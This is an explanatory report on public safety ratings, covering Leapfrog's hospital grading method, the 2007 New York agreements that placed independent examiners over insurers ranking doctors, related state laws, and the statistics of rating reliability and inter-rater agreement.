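# Public rankings of organisations' safety practices: accuracy, transparency, independent criteria and appeal

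## What is a public safety rating, and how is one made?

A public safety rating is a published judgement of how well an organisation protects people from harm, given in a form that non-experts can use at a glance, such as a letter, a row of stars or a place in a table. Patients come across these ratings when they choose a hospital, and diners see them on restaurant doors. The rater is the body that produces and publishes the rating. The rated organisation is the one whose practices are graded, whether or not it agreed to take part. A scorecard is a table of several organisations' grades on the same criteria.

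### Raters and forms of rating

Some raters have legal powers. The Food Standards Agency, a British regulator, runs a hygiene rating scheme with local authorities, whose officers inspect restaurants, shops and other food businesses. According to the agency's *How food hygiene ratings work*, each business receives a rating from 5 (very good standards) to 0 (urgent improvement necessary). An officer who finds very poor hygiene and food that may be unsafe to eat must act, by closing the business if necessary.

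The Leapfrog Group, a US non-profit that works on patient safety, has no such power. Twice a year it grades most general hospitals from A to F, using figures published by the federal government and a voluntary hospital survey. Other raters are companies with a commercial interest in the field they rate. In 2008, Mondaq reported, most US health insurers rated doctors on their own websites using their own measures, and some physician groups complained that the measures focused too much on cost. An insurer pays the doctors it rates and saves money when patients switch to cheaper ones. New York's agreements with insurers had tried to limit this conflict of interest in 2007.

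Ratings also differ in form. A ranking puts organisations in order. *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital* (Castro, 2026) reported Leapfrog's ranking of US states by the share of their graded hospitals that earned an A in November 2026. Connecticut came first with 64.3 per cent, and five states with no A hospitals tied for last. A ranking shows which organisations are ahead but not by how much, and one comes first even if all perform poorly. Small changes can also move positions a long way. Montana dropped from fifth to 35th in six months as its share of A hospitals fell from 44.4 to 22.2 per cent, which could happen if two hospitals out of nine lost their A grades.

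A tiered rating sorts organisations into a few ordered classes, such as Leapfrog's letter grades or the food hygiene numbers. The simplest form has two classes, as in Scotland's separate food hygiene scheme, where a business either passes or has to improve.

### From evidence to a grade

Most tiered ratings start from a composite score, which is a weighted sum of several indicators, the individual items on which the rater scores an organisation. The standard manual is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Mazziotta (2024), in a webinar for statisticians, divided the work into ten steps, from a theoretical framework to the display of results. A rater of named organisations must also decide whom to rate first, and what to do afterwards if one of them objects that a figure is wrong. Leapfrog publishes enough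 of its method for an outsider to follow a hospital through the whole process.

Making a rating begins with deciding which organisations to exclude, so a missing rating is not necessarily a bad sign. The Leapfrog Group's *Scoring Methodology* (2026) excludes small rural "critical access" hospitals, veterans' hospitals and free-standing children's hospitals because there is too little public data on them. It also excludes any hospital that lacks data for too many of the measures. Under the British food scheme, officers inspect childminders, and newsagents that sell wrapped sweets, but do not rate them.

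Leapfrog next chooses its indicators, with advice from an expert panel. It uses up to 22, divided into two domains that each count for half of the grade. One domain covers precautions, such as whether doctors order drugs through a computer system that catches errors. The other covers harm to patients, such as bloodstream infections. Twelve of the 22 come from Leapfrog's own survey and the others from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older Americans. If a hospital has no score on an indicator, Leapfrog usually spreads its weight over the other indicators in that domain.

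An infection ratio and a survey score cannot simply be added together, so Leapfrog converts each into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a hospital differs from the national average:

z = (hospital's score − national mean) / standard deviation

For measures of harm it reverses the subtraction, so that a higher z-score is always better. For hand hygiene, a hospital that meets the full standard gets 100 points and one in the next category down gets 70. In spring 2026 the national mean was 78.21 and the standard deviation 34.63, which gives z-scores of 0.63 and −0.24. Because each hospital is compared with the average, its z-score can fall even when its own performance hasn't worsened, if enough others improve.

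Leapfrog then gives each measure a weight, calculated as evidence + (impact × opportunity × number of component measures). Evidence is 1 or 2, depending on how well research supports the measure. Impact runs from 1 to 3 and reflects how many patients the problem affects and how badly. Opportunity rises with the spread between hospitals, because Leapfrog reasons that there is little to improve on a measure where all hospitals do equally well. Hand hygiene, for example, comes to 2 + (2 × 1.44 × 1), or 4.88, which becomes a weight of 4.9 per cent after Leapfrog scales each domain to 50 per cent. The heaviest measure, a federal composite of ten kinds of complication, has a weight of 15 per cent. Leapfrog multiplies every z-score by its weight, adds the products, and adds 3 to keep the totals positive.

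The resulting number, usually between 1 and 4, is then converted to a letter using cut points, the scores at which one tier ends and the next begins. In The Leapfrog Group's *Explanation of Hospital Safety Grades* (2026), an A starts at 3.202, a B at 2.991, a C at 2.401 and a D at 1.837. Leapfrog does not round, so 3.2019 is a B. The University of Virginia's medical center scored 3.18 in spring 2026 and got a B, as The Cavalier Daily's *University Medical Center nears top safety grade, looks to improve in November* (2026) reported. It missed an A by 0.02, and moving up one category in hand hygiene, from 70 points to 100, adds about 0.04 to a hospital's score.

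Cut points also determine how much a grade distinguishes one organisation from another. With the same thresholds in November 2026, about 900 (38 per cent) of the 2,366 graded hospitals received an A, and three received an F.

Before publication, hospitals can check their data on a private website. At this stage, Leapfrog corrects survey data only if Leapfrog itself recorded or calculated something wrongly. According to The Leapfrog Group's *How Safe is Your Hospital?*, it then fixes the cut points and, after that, lets hospitals preview their letter grades. British food businesses also have remedies after they are rated. Bury Council's *Check a food hygiene rating* explains that businesses can appeal, which means asking someone with the power to change the rating to reconsider it. They can also use a right of reply to put their own statement beside the rating, or request a new inspection.

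### An invented example

The effect of the weights is easier to see in a smaller example. Suppose a rater grades three ferry companies from 0 to 100 on the quality of their written safety policy, how many of their crew have completed emergency drills, and their injury record, where a high score means few injuries. The last two columns give the composite score under two sets of weights, listed in the order policy, drills, injuries.

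| Company | Written policy | Crew drills | Injury record | Weights 50/30/20 | Weights 20/30/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | 80 | 40 | 77 | 62 |
| Birch | 50 | 70 | 90 | 64 | 76 |
| Cedar | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If policy counts most, Alder leads and Birch is last. If injuries count most, the order reverses. With equal weights, all three score 70, so the order the public sees comes entirely from the rater's choice of weights.

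Cut points, the scores at which each grade begins, then widen the gap. If an A starts at 75, a B at 65, and anything lower is a C, Alder gets an A under one set of weights and a C under the other, and Birch gets the reverse, even though the ferries operate the same way in both cases. If an A starts at 78 instead, no one earns one under either set. Mazziotta's ten steps include a sensitivity analysis, in which the rater recalculates the scores under other reasonable choices to check whether the order changes. Here it would, so a careful rater would report a tie.

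### Measuring precautions and measuring harm

The ferry companies' three indicators are of different kinds. Health researchers use the Donabedian model, named after the physician who devised it, to sort measures of quality into structure, process and outcome. Structure is what an organisation has, such as a written policy or enough qualified staff. Process is what it does, measured, for example, by how many of the crew went through the drill. Outcome is what happened to people.

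The public cares about outcomes, but most of the health care measures that raters publish are process measures, according to *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality. British hygiene inspections similarly assess how staff handle food, the state of the premises and how the business manages safety, rather than how many customers fell ill.

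One reason is convenience. The Josie King Foundation's *Measurement*, a teaching text on health care improvement, treats structure and process as easier to measure than outcome, but outcome as more important. Another reason is fairness, because a patient's death may depend more on how ill the patient was than on anything the hospital did. A rater therefore has to adjust for differences between patients, and AHRQ warns that weak adjustment methods can produce misleading results.

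Another obstacle, and for safety probably the hardest to overcome, is that accidents are rare. In Leapfrog's figures, surgeons leave an object inside a patient at an average rate of 0.011 per 1,000 Medicare discharges. A hospital with 10,000 such discharges over the two years of data should expect about 0.11 cases, so it has a 90 per cent chance of recording none. A hospital three times as dangerous still has a 72 per cent chance of recording none. The public can therefore learn very little from a record of zero accidents about which kind of hospital it is, whereas an inspector can quickly find out whether anyone counts the instruments after an operation.

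As a compromise, Leapfrog gives each domain half of the grade. If it had applied its weighting formula across all 22 measures, outcomes would have made up about 62 per cent of the grade.

Ratings based on precautions have a weakness, because a precaution can exist only on paper or be so common that it doesn't distinguish one organisation from another. One measure in Leapfrog's hospital survey awards up to 120 points for leadership structures that support a culture of safety, and the national average is 117.78. Hospitals supply the answers themselves. The measure cannot help a patient choose between hospitals, though nearly all of them may really have excellent safety leadership. AI developers now receive grades made in much the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies from A to F, and only one of its six domains deals with demonstrated outcomes.

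### Four standards and two errors

A rater makes many choices in turning evidence into a letter grade, and a rated organisation that could lose customers has reason to contest each one. Doctors and insurers in the United States fought over such choices, and much of the settlement is in the Consumer-Purchaser Disclosure Project's *Patient Charter for Physician Performance Measurement, Reporting and Tiering Programs*, which consumer, labour and employer groups agreed with insurers and physicians' organisations in 2008. Four standards for any public rating follow from that dispute.

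The data should be accurate and reasonably current, and the rater should be frank about the data's limits. Under the heading of accuracy, the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Public Reporting of Physician Performance, Guiding Principles* calls for a clear description of those limits. The process should be open enough for an outsider to see the indicators, sources and weights and recalculate the score.

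The criteria should come from someone with no stake in who does well. *Consumer-Purchaser Disclosure Project Patient Charter for Physician Performance Measurement* (Bau, 2015) lists reliance on national standards among the Charter's principles. The Charter's backers also wanted outside assessment of the insurers that did the rating. Finally, the rated organisation should be able to correct or appeal its rating. MDedge reported that under the Charter, doctors would see their data and could challenge them before publication.

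These standards guard against two errors. A rater can condemn a safe organisation, which then loses customers and reputation it deserved to keep, or reassure the public about an unsafe one, which puts the people who trust the grade at risk. On the same evidence, a stricter cut point makes false reassurance rarer but false condemnation more common, so reducing both requires better evidence or better criteria. Bad criteria can cause both errors at once. If injuries are the best sign of danger at sea, the policy-heavy weights gave the most dangerous of the three ferry companies an A and the safest a C.

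An undeserved low grade is more likely to come to light than an undeserved high one. Birch would protest at its C, and an appeal procedure would give it a way to do so. Alder has no reason to query its A, and its passengers do not know the grade is wrong. An appeal open only to rated organisations will therefore correct undeserved low grades far more often than undeserved high ones, so outsiders with access to the data and the method must catch the high ones.

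## What did New York require of insurers that ranked doctors?

In 2007 New York's Attorney General, Andrew Cuomo, investigated health insurers that ranked doctors. By December seven of them had agreed to follow ranking rules that his office had worked out with doctors' organisations and consumer groups. Each insurer that ranked doctors had to pay an outside body, called a ratings examiner, to check that it was following the rules.

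### Cuomo's objections

The insurers sorted doctors, usually specialists, into tiers using their own measures of quality and cost, and patients who chose a lower-ranked doctor could pay more. King (2008) explained in *'Physician Transparency' Movement Advances Thanks to New York Attorney General* that employers could use the rankings to steer their workers, for example by lowering the copayment (the patient's share of the bill) for a preferred doctor.

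*New York agreement refines doctor-rating criteria* (Berry, 2007) reports that Cuomo's office first wrote to UnitedHealth on 13 July 2007, warning that the insurer's planned rankings would probably confuse or even deceive consumers. UnitedHealth postponed them. Aetna and Cigna received similar letters on 16 August, and Cuomo's office questioned three more insurers in October.

One of the three objections that Insurance Journal reported from the August letters was that the rankings relied on claims data (the bills doctors send to insurers), which are prone to error when used to rank individual doctors. For example, a bill may show that a doctor ordered a blood test but not what the test found. *Cuomo-Cigna Deal* (Reichard, 2007) quoted further problems from the letter to Cigna. An insurer may have too few patients per doctor for a meaningful score, and when several doctors treat the same patient,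 it may hold one of them responsible for all the care. Cuomo's office suggested auditing the claims data, even if only by random sample.

The insurers also did not disclose how accurate their rankings were. Cigna had not shown its data even to the doctors it ranked, so neither the doctors nor their patients could point out mistakes.

The remaining objection was to the insurers' profit motive. Cuomo's office feared that patients would choose doctors "because they are cheap rather than because they are good". Business Insurance's *UnitedHealthcare to delay quality program* (2007) reports UnitedHealth's reply that employers and individuals had asked for such programmes because inconsistent quality and rising costs frustrated them. Cuomo accepted that patients also have an interest in cost.

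The Attorney General could draw on existing state law, which already required health plans to tell doctors what information they used to judge performance, to consult them on the method, and to let them explain anything unusual about their patients. Don Moy, general counsel of the state medical society, told Westfair Online that the Attorney General could stop insurers from spreading deceptive information but could not ban rankings outright.

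### The Cigna agreement

Cigna signed first, on 29 October 2007. It admitted no wrongdoing and promised to change its programme within 30 days.

The agreement allowed Cigna to measure cost but not to base its rankings on cost alone. Cigna had to calculate quality and cost-efficiency separately, disclose each as such, and state the weight given to each if it combined them. As with the ferry companies, the weights can decide who ranks higher, but patients who can see the separate scores can weigh them for themselves. The wording that Reichard quotes does not ban the use of cost data to rank doctors, although some accounts of the deal, including King's, describe such a ban.

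Cigna had to judge quality using measures from the National Quality Forum wherever they existed. The forum is a public-private group in which health care providers, insurers, consumers and government officials agree on measures. Where the forum had no measure, Cigna could use those of other consensus bodies or nationally recognised guidelines. The insurer could therefore no longer invent a definition of quality that favoured cheaper doctors, although it could still choose among the accepted measures.

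Several clauses addressed weaknesses in the data. Cigna had to adjust its cost comparisons for the complexity of each doctor's cases and compare doctors only with others in the same specialty and local market. It also had to disclose how many cases each rating was based on and how it decided which doctor was responsible for a patient who had seen several.

Doctors would receive an explanation of the method and could appeal against an incorrect ranking. Cigna would also pay an independent organisation up to $100,000 to find clearer ways of explaining the programme to patients.

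The last main clause created the ratings examiner. The insurer nominated and paid for the examiner, but the Attorney General had to approve the choice. The examiner had to be a national standard-setting organisation and report to the Attorney General every six months. These terms also appear in the New York Attorney General's *Empire Blue Cross Blue Shield Enters Into Agreement* (2007), a press release on a later deal with the state's largest insurer.

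Cigna said its list of preferred doctors would stay the same under the agreement. Insurance Journal reported that the agreement included no finding that the company had ranked doctors by cost alone. Cigna's chief medical officer, Jeffrey Kang, told the trade magazine Managed Care that the company already did much of what the agreement required. He expected improvements in how it notified doctors and informed patients, and he considered outside oversight an important step.

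Aetna, Empire, UnitedHealth and several regional insurers followed within weeks. One of the regional insurers, Independent Health of Buffalo, signed even though it did not rank doctors, as Health Imaging's *Another payor adopts New York AG's doctor-ranking code* reported. Cigna, Aetna, UnitedHealth and Empire's parent company, WellPoint, said they would apply the rules nationwide.

Insurers had practical reasons to sign. Peter Lee, who ran the Pacific Business Group on Health and helped negotiate the accord, told Managed Care that an insurer that ignored the issue would probably face legislation and litigation in one state after another. The rules also let each insurer choose its own formula. Lee defended this, saying that ways of measuring doctors were still developing and no state should dictate the right one.

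### How the examiner checked the insurers

Cuomo approved the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA) as Cigna's examiner in February 2008, the first appointment under the rules, according to ThinkAdvisor's *CIGNA Offers Doctor Rating Plan to New York AG* (2008). NCQA is a non-profit that has developed programmes to accredit health plans since 1990. Cigna's spokesman had already said that a consortium of medical societies would not count as independent, because doctors ran it. NCQA had a tie to insurers because it accredited health plans, so the Attorney General's power to reject a nominee was an important safeguard.

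NCQA's *Ratings Examiner Report on New York Health Plan Methodologies* describes how a review works. A team that includes at least one trained physician reads the insurer's policies and the messages it sends to doctors and patients. The team also visits the insurer to confirm that staff follow those policies, and a panel of physicians makes the final scoring decisions. NCQA reviews each insurer at least every two years and may do so sooner if the insurer changes its programme. An insurer that falls short must take corrective action within six months, or faster if the Attorney General or NCQA demands it.

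The requirements come from NCQA's own standards for insurers that measure doctors. The version for reviews after July 2013 has four parts.

| Part | What NCQA checks |
|---|---|
| PQ 1 | Whether the insurer uses standard quality measures, has a sound method, measures doctors at least every two years, verifies its calculations and draws on data from beyond its own claims |
| PQ 2 | Whether doctors can see the measures and methods, ask for corrections and get a timely answer |
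| PQ 3 | Whether patients and employers get a clear explanation and can see the method, and whether the insurer handles complaints as its own procedure requires |
| PQ 4 | Whether the insurer consults doctors, consumers and employers on the design, asks for feedback on its reports and corrects weaknesses |

An earlier version, in NCQA's *Requirement Details for Reviews Prior to January 1, 2011*, shows how such general terms became requirements an examiner could test. At least 45 days before acting on its results, an insurer had to give doctors their own results, with estimates of statistical reliability, and offer a full explanation. Doctors could then submit more data and ask for a correction. The insurer had to investigate each request and give the doctor its decision, with specific reasons, before it acted. NCQA's summary of PQ 2 in the 2013 version still includes the right to request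 corrections and does not limit it to the period before publication.

The earlier version also allowed an insurer to report a result to customers only if it rested on at least 30 observations or showed a difference in performance with at least 90 per cent confidence. Because either condition was enough, insurers could report quite uncertain results. For example, if 24 of a doctor's 30 patients received a recommended test, the score is 80 per cent, but a 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 92 per cent. Even at the 90 per cent confidence level, about 100 of 1,000 doctors who all perform equally well would appear to differ from the average by chance alone.

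The requirements only partly addressed Cuomo's complaint that insurers hid their accuracy rates. Doctors received reliability estimates for their own results, while patients received only a general warning that ratings have a risk of error and should not be the sole basis for choosing a doctor. The pre-2011 list did not require insurers to publish how often their ratings were likely to be wrong.

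### Results and criticism

MDedge's *Physician Ratings Meet Standards* reported that, in some of the first published results, two Aetna plans complied fully with all eight requirements that NCQA had reviewed. NCQA had already published reviews of two Cigna plans and was examining UnitedHealthcare. Its New York website later listed plans from Aetna, Cigna, MVP, Oxford and UnitedHealthcare.

However, full marks were to be expected. NCQA explains on the same site that the Attorney General required complete compliance, and that an insurer that missed a requirement had to correct the fault and be evaluated again. A perfect score therefore means that an insurer has met the minimum, so patients cannot use it to find the insurer with the most accurate rankings. Some requirements could also go untested. NCQA checked a sample of patients' complaints to see whether the insurer had answered them properly,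 but it marked this requirement "Not Applicable" if there were fewer than eight complaints.

Stephan Hermele, a doctor and secretary of the Ulster County medical society, had doubted from the start that the arrangement would work. He told Westfair Online that Cigna only had to respond every six months and pledge it was following the rules, which he called "a bit of an honor system". He thought insurers would put their own finances ahead of patients' welfare, and that an independent body should do the rating. Cigna's spokesman, Wendell Potter, answered that no independent ranking organisation existed. He also said Cigna had developed its measures with doctors' groups, and that its members had a right to the best available information on quality and cost.

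NCQA's reviews were much more than a pledge, because examiners visited the insurers and read what they had sent to doctors. Hermele's criticism is still partly valid. The agreements called for a report every six months, but NCQA had to review each insurer only once every two years, so at that minimum pace three in four reports would come without a new full review. NCQA also examined methods, and its published reports leave out the ratings of individual doctors. An insurer could pass with a sound written method and still put many doctors in the wrong tier, and the reviews did not measure how often that happened.

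The rules also had gaps. King, a lawyer, argued that they were written for tiered networks that steer patients, and arguably did not reach an insurer that published flawed data without using it to steer patients. NCQA reviewed only insurers that ranked doctors and had signed an agreement. American Medical News (2007) reported that in November 2007 the leaders of both houses of the state legislature said they would introduce a bill to make the rules law. Years later, NCQA still described its reviews as based on the agreements.

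It is unclear whether the New York examinations still take place. The latest requirements for them on NCQA's website date from July 2013. NCQA's *Corrections, Clarifications and Policy Changes to the 2013 PHQ Standards and Guidelines* (2020) shows that it was still revising the parent standards in November 2020, but those standards also serve a separate certification programme, so the revisions do not prove that the New York examinations continued.

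The revisions did make failure in that certification programme more visible. In 2019 NCQA deleted a statement that it did not publish the names of organisations it had refused to certify. Under the revised policy it reports a refusal publicly for one year, or until a new review replaces that decision. An insurer that withdraws early but keeps ranking doctors appears on NCQA's public report card as "Revoked", so it cannot hide a bad result by withdrawing.

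### The Patient Charter and state laws

The Patient Charter of April 2008 extended the idea of an examiner beyond New York. Its supporters included the American Medical Association and four of the largest insurers, according to KFF Health News' *Health Insurers, Physician Organizations, Patient Advocates To Develop Standards for Rating Physicians*. An insurer that adopted the Charter had three months to hire an independent reviewer, which then had six months to complete its review. The insurer then had to be reviewed again at least every three years, according to the Consumer-Purchaser Disclosure Project's implementation notes.

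The Charter required more of reviewers than the New York deals did, judging by published accounts of the deals. Reviewers had to invite public comment on their standards, test those standards on several organisations and disclose their scoring methods. The Charter was weaker on enforcement, because no public official approved the reviewer or could compel an insurer to take part. Its backers could only publish the names of insurers that had adopted it. They also thought its criteria should apply to anyone who published ratings of doctors, including government agencies and non-profit groups.

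Some states preferred their own arrangements. Dolores Mitchell, who ran the Massachusetts commission that buys health insurance for public employees, told Managed Care that New York was only one state in fifty. Her commission required its insurers to pool all their claims so that they could rank doctors on far more data than any one insurer held. Pooling addresses the problem of small samples, which disclosure alone cannot solve.

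The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1888* allowed insurers to rank doctors only if they followed nationally recognised standards, gave each doctor 45 days' written notice of a proposed rating, and let the doctor dispute it before publication. Insurers also had to disclose their measures before the evaluation period began, which would prevent them from choosing measures after seeing which doctors did well. The current law, in Counsel Stack's *Physician Ranking Requirements*, now also requires the standards to come from an organisation that the state's insurance commissioner has designated.

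Maryland copied the New York model most closely. A bill in the Maryland General Assembly proposed that insurers pay for a ratings examiner, which would also oversee appeals. Under the resulting law, as published by Counsel Stack, a state commission approves the examiners, which must require insurers to calculate cost and quality separately and disclose how much each counts towards a combined score. An examiner also qualifies automatically if a national consortium of employer, consumer and labour organisations has approved its certification programme. The group behind the Patient Charter fits that description of a consortium.

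The Maryland law is more specific about appeals. Another section of it, on Counsel Stack, requires an insurer to give a doctor 45 days' notice of a new or revised rating, along with the data, the method and instructions for appealing. If the doctor appeals in time, the insurer may not disclose the rating until it has investigated and decided the appeal. Its website must explain that a doctor may have no current rating because of a pending appeal. The delay protects doctors from losing patients over a mistake, but it also keeps correct low ratings from the public during the investigation. The insurer defines what counts as a timely appeal, so it has some control over how often appeals delay ratings.

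## How accurate are the data and the scores?

NCQA's reviews in New York did not establish how many doctors were in the wrong tier. In 2009 RAND, a US research organisation, published a tutorial for NCQA on how to estimate that number. Chance is only one of four sources of error in a rating. The rater may have its facts wrong, or too few observations to distinguish performance from chance. It may compare organisations unfairly because some take harder cases. Or the grade may depend on a weight or cut point that another sensible rater would have set differently. More data of the same kind help mainly when there are too few observations.

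### Wrong facts

Raters can differ even on whether an accident happened. *Hospital Rating Organizations' Quality and Patient Safety Scores* (Badr, Nahle and colleagues, 2024) compared what four US raters had published about 2,384 hospitals in 2023. Leapfrog's data showed that surgeons had left an object inside a patient at 198 of the hospitals. Healthgrades, a commercial rater, listed 444. Only 164 hospitals were on both lists. The two raters may have covered different periods or patients, so both lists could be accurate, but someone who looked only at Leapfrog's would have missed 280 of the hospitals that Healthgrades listed.

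Errors also arise when organisations describe themselves too favourably in a survey, or when a rater fills a gap with an assumed value (imputation). Data can be out of date too. Badr and colleagues point out that hospital ratings often rely on data 12 to 24 months old, and a hospital with an excellent record may have got worse since then.

### Too few observations

Suppose two hospitals are equally safe and one has three infections this year while the other has six. A rater that sees only the counts will rank them anyway. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences and not chance, and RAND's tutorial gives a formula for it:

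R = V / (V + W/n)

V is the variance in true performance between organisations. W is the variance in results from one case to the next within one organisation, and n is the number of observations per organisation. As n grows, lucky and unlucky results cancel out, W/n shrinks and R approaches 1.

If V = 1 and W = 9, then with nine observations per organisation W/n is 1 and R is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, so half of the variation in the scores is noise. Raising R to 0.7 takes 21 observations, which is 12 more, but raising it to 0.9 takes 81, which is another 60.

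Chance errors are most likely to put an organisation on the wrong side of a cut point when its true performance is close to that point. The next table shows the probability that an organisation scores below the cut point when its true performance is above it, at different distances measured in standard deviations of true performance. The table uses the same numbers and assumes that the rater fixed the cut point in advance and that chance errors follow a bell curve.

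| Observations | Reliability | True performance 0.1 above | 0.5 above | 1 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.5 | 46% | 31% | 16% |
| 21 | 0.7 | 44% | 22% | 6% |
| 81 | 0.9 | 38% | 7% | 0.1% |

Twenty-one observations are usually enough to grade an organisation correctly if it is well clear of the grade boundary, but if it is very close to the boundary, the grade is not much more reliable than a coin toss even with 81 observations.

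RAND calculated how often doctors are mislabelled when a rater labels those with the top quarter of scores "high-performing". At a reliability of 0.7, 29 per cent of the doctors who belong in the top quarter miss the label, so in a field of 100 doctors, about seven of the 25 labels go to the wrong people. About ten labels are misplaced at a reliability of 0.5, and four even at 0.9. RAND's tutorial cites a rule of thumb from psychological testing that reliability should be 0.9 for conclusions about individuals, while 0.7 to 0.8 is acceptable for groups.

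Reliability also depends on how much the organisations differ from each other. If those in the example were more alike, so that V fell from 1 to 0.25, the same 81 observations would give a reliability of 0.69 instead of 0.9. A minimum sample, such as the 30 observations in NCQA's earlier rules, therefore does little to guarantee reliability. Thirty observations give a reliability of 0.77 when V is 1 and 0.45 when V is 0.25.

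Low reliability does less harm when a rater checks each organisation against a fixed standard than when it ranks them against each other. If every kitchen in a town is spotless, inspectors cannot reliably say which is cleanest, and R is close to zero, but every pass they award is correct. The risk of a wrong pass or fail depends on how large the chance error is compared with the kitchen's distance from the pass mark.

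### The test on doctors' costs

The insurers' cost rankings did badly on this measure. *Physician Cost Profiling* (Adams, Mehrotra and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2010) pooled claims from four Massachusetts health plans for 2004 and 2005. Commercial software grouped the claims into episodes of care, such as the treatment of one heart attack or one urinary tract infection. The researchers assigned each episode to a doctor, scored each doctor's costs across all their episodes, and estimated how reliable each score was.

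Reliability was below 0.7 for 59 per cent of the doctors. Median reliability by specialty ranged from 0.05 for vascular surgeons to 0.79 for gastroenterologists and for ear, nose and throat specialists. Adams and colleagues estimated that in a two-tier insurance plan, where the cheapest quarter of doctors are labelled "lower cost", 22 per cent of all doctors would be in the wrong tier.

The reason is that medical costs vary widely from patient to patient. *Incorporating statistical uncertainty in the use of physician cost profiles* (Adams, McGlynn and colleagues, 2010), a companion paper on the same claims, reported that an episode assigned to a cardiologist cost $2,300 on average, with a standard deviation of $13,322. A few very ill patients can therefore make an ordinary doctor look expensive. The median vascular surgeon in that paper had 100 episodes, well over the usual minimum of 30.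 If 100 episodes give a reliability of 0.05, the formula implies that a surgeon would need about 4,400 episodes to reach 0.7.

The 22 per cent estimate covers only errors due to chance. It assumes that the insurer assigned each episode to the right doctor and adjusted properly for how ill the patients were.

### Unfair comparison

Two equally good hospitals can have different overall death rates because they treat different mixes of patients. If 1 per cent of routine patients and 5 per cent of emergency patients die at both hospitals, but emergencies make up 20 per cent of patients at one and 60 per cent at the other, their overall death rates are 1.8 and 3.4 per cent. A rater comparing these overall rates would wrongly conclude that the second hospital is worse, and collecting more data would only make the rater more confident in that conclusion.

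The usual correction divides the observed result by the result expected for the same mix of patients, which gives both hospitals a ratio of 1. The Massachusetts researchers did this with costs. For each episode, the expected cost was the average for that condition among doctors in the same specialty treating patients with a similar burden of other illnesses.

Adjustments can use only recorded information, and experts disagree about how to make them. *Do differences in profiling criteria bias performance measurements?* compared several cost indices for medical clinics in South Korea. Two indices that sorted patients by illness in different ways agreed on 71 per cent of clinics, but agreement fell to 55 per cent when one index included pharmacy costs and the other did not.

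Highly reliable scores can still have this problem. RAND warns that if one doctor's patients tend to ignore medical advice and another's follow it, the difference will show up year after year. The formula counts this difference between patients as a real difference between the doctors.

### Weights, cut points and other choices

The invented ferry companies changed places when the rater changed the weights. Pollock, Ubl and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of changing weights on real hospitals in *Simulating the Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings With Random Measure Weights*. They took the 45 measures behind the federal government's star ratings for 2,700 US hospitals and recalculated the scores 100,000 times, each time with random weights. Nearly half of the hospitals (47.7 per cent) reached the top tenth at least once, but only 9 per cent were there in at least half of the runs. Of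 the hospitals with five stars, 38 per cent were in the top tenth in fewer than half of the runs.

"At least once in 100,000" is a very low bar, and no expert panel would choose weights at random. The more useful result is that the broad order held up. Five-star hospitals averaged the 89th percentile across the runs, three-star hospitals the 45th and one-star hospitals the 10th. The choice of weights matters a lot when separating a five-star hospital from a good four-star one, but much less when separating the best from the worst.

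Less visible choices can matter as much as the weights. One is the rule for deciding which doctor is responsible for an episode of care, which few patients looking at a tier would guess exists. The Massachusetts team assigned each episode to the doctor who billed the largest share of the professional fees, provided that share was at least 30 per cent. *Is Physician Cost Profiling Ready for Prime Time?* (Mehrotra, Adams and colleagues, 2010), a summary of this research, reported that between 17 and 61 per cent of doctors would move to another cost category under a different rule.

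### Several ratings of the same hospitals

In a 2015 paper in the journal Health Affairs, J. Matthew Austin of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues compared four national hospital ratings from mid-2012 to mid-2013: Leapfrog, Healthgrades, U.S. News & World Report and Consumer Reports. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Which hospitals are best or worst?* (2015), 844 hospitals were high performers on at least one of the four ratings, but only 10 per cent of those were high performers on a second. None was a high performer on all four.

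The Hospitalist reported that all four raters had covered the same 83 hospitals but had not unanimously rated any of them high or low. In several cases, one system's high performer was another's low performer, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Best and worst hospital rankings often conflict, confuse consumers*.

Badr and colleagues found much the same in 2023, with a larger sample that was not limited to highly ranked hospitals. They converted Leapfrog's letters and the government's stars to the same five-point scale. The two ratings differed for 70 per cent of hospitals, and for 25 per cent they were at least two steps apart. Eight hospitals had an A from Leapfrog and one star from the government. The ratings matched for 30 per cent of hospitals, compared with about 24 per cent that would have matched by chance if the ratings were unrelated, given how many hospitals fell in each class.

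These ratings can disagree without any of them being inaccurate, because they measure different things and a hospital could be excellent at rare operations but careless about infections. Leapfrog concentrates on safety, the government's star ratings include readmissions and patients' experience, and U.S. News gives weight to a hospital's reputation among doctors. NEJM Journal Watch noted that in Austin's study U.S. News seemed to favour major teaching hospitals and Consumer Reports small ones.

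That explanation works less well when two raters claim to measure the same thing. U.S. News and Healthgrades both score hospitals on how many heart failure patients survive for 30 days, and Badr and colleagues found different scores at 51 per cent of the 2,357 hospitals with data. Differences in dates, patients and adjustment methods presumably explain much of this, but a patient sees only two verdicts on the same question. (Badr's team works for a hospital system, and Pollock's for the Mayo Clinic, so both have an employer that receives such ratings. Anyone can repeat their comparisons from public data.)

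### When inspectors judge

Many safety ratings depend on an inspector's judgement, so the result may vary with the inspector. Ofsted (2019), England's schools inspectorate, calls the degree of agreement among inspectors "inter-rater reliability". It distinguishes agreement on the overall judgement from agreement on particular indicators, such as the quality of a lesson.

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two inspectors agree, but it can flatter them. If each rates 90 per cent of schools as good, they will agree on 82 per cent of schools even if they never look at one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

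kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two inspectors actually agreed on 90 per cent of schools, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar index that can handle many raters and can treat a small disagreement on an ordered scale as less serious than a large one.

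Ofsted's *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017) describes a test during real inspections of primary schools already rated "good". Two inspectors visited each school on the same day and worked separately to decide whether it was still good or needed a full inspection. They agreed at 22 of 24 schools. Eleven of the inspections became full ones, including the two where the inspectors disagreed. These figures give a kappa of about 0.83.

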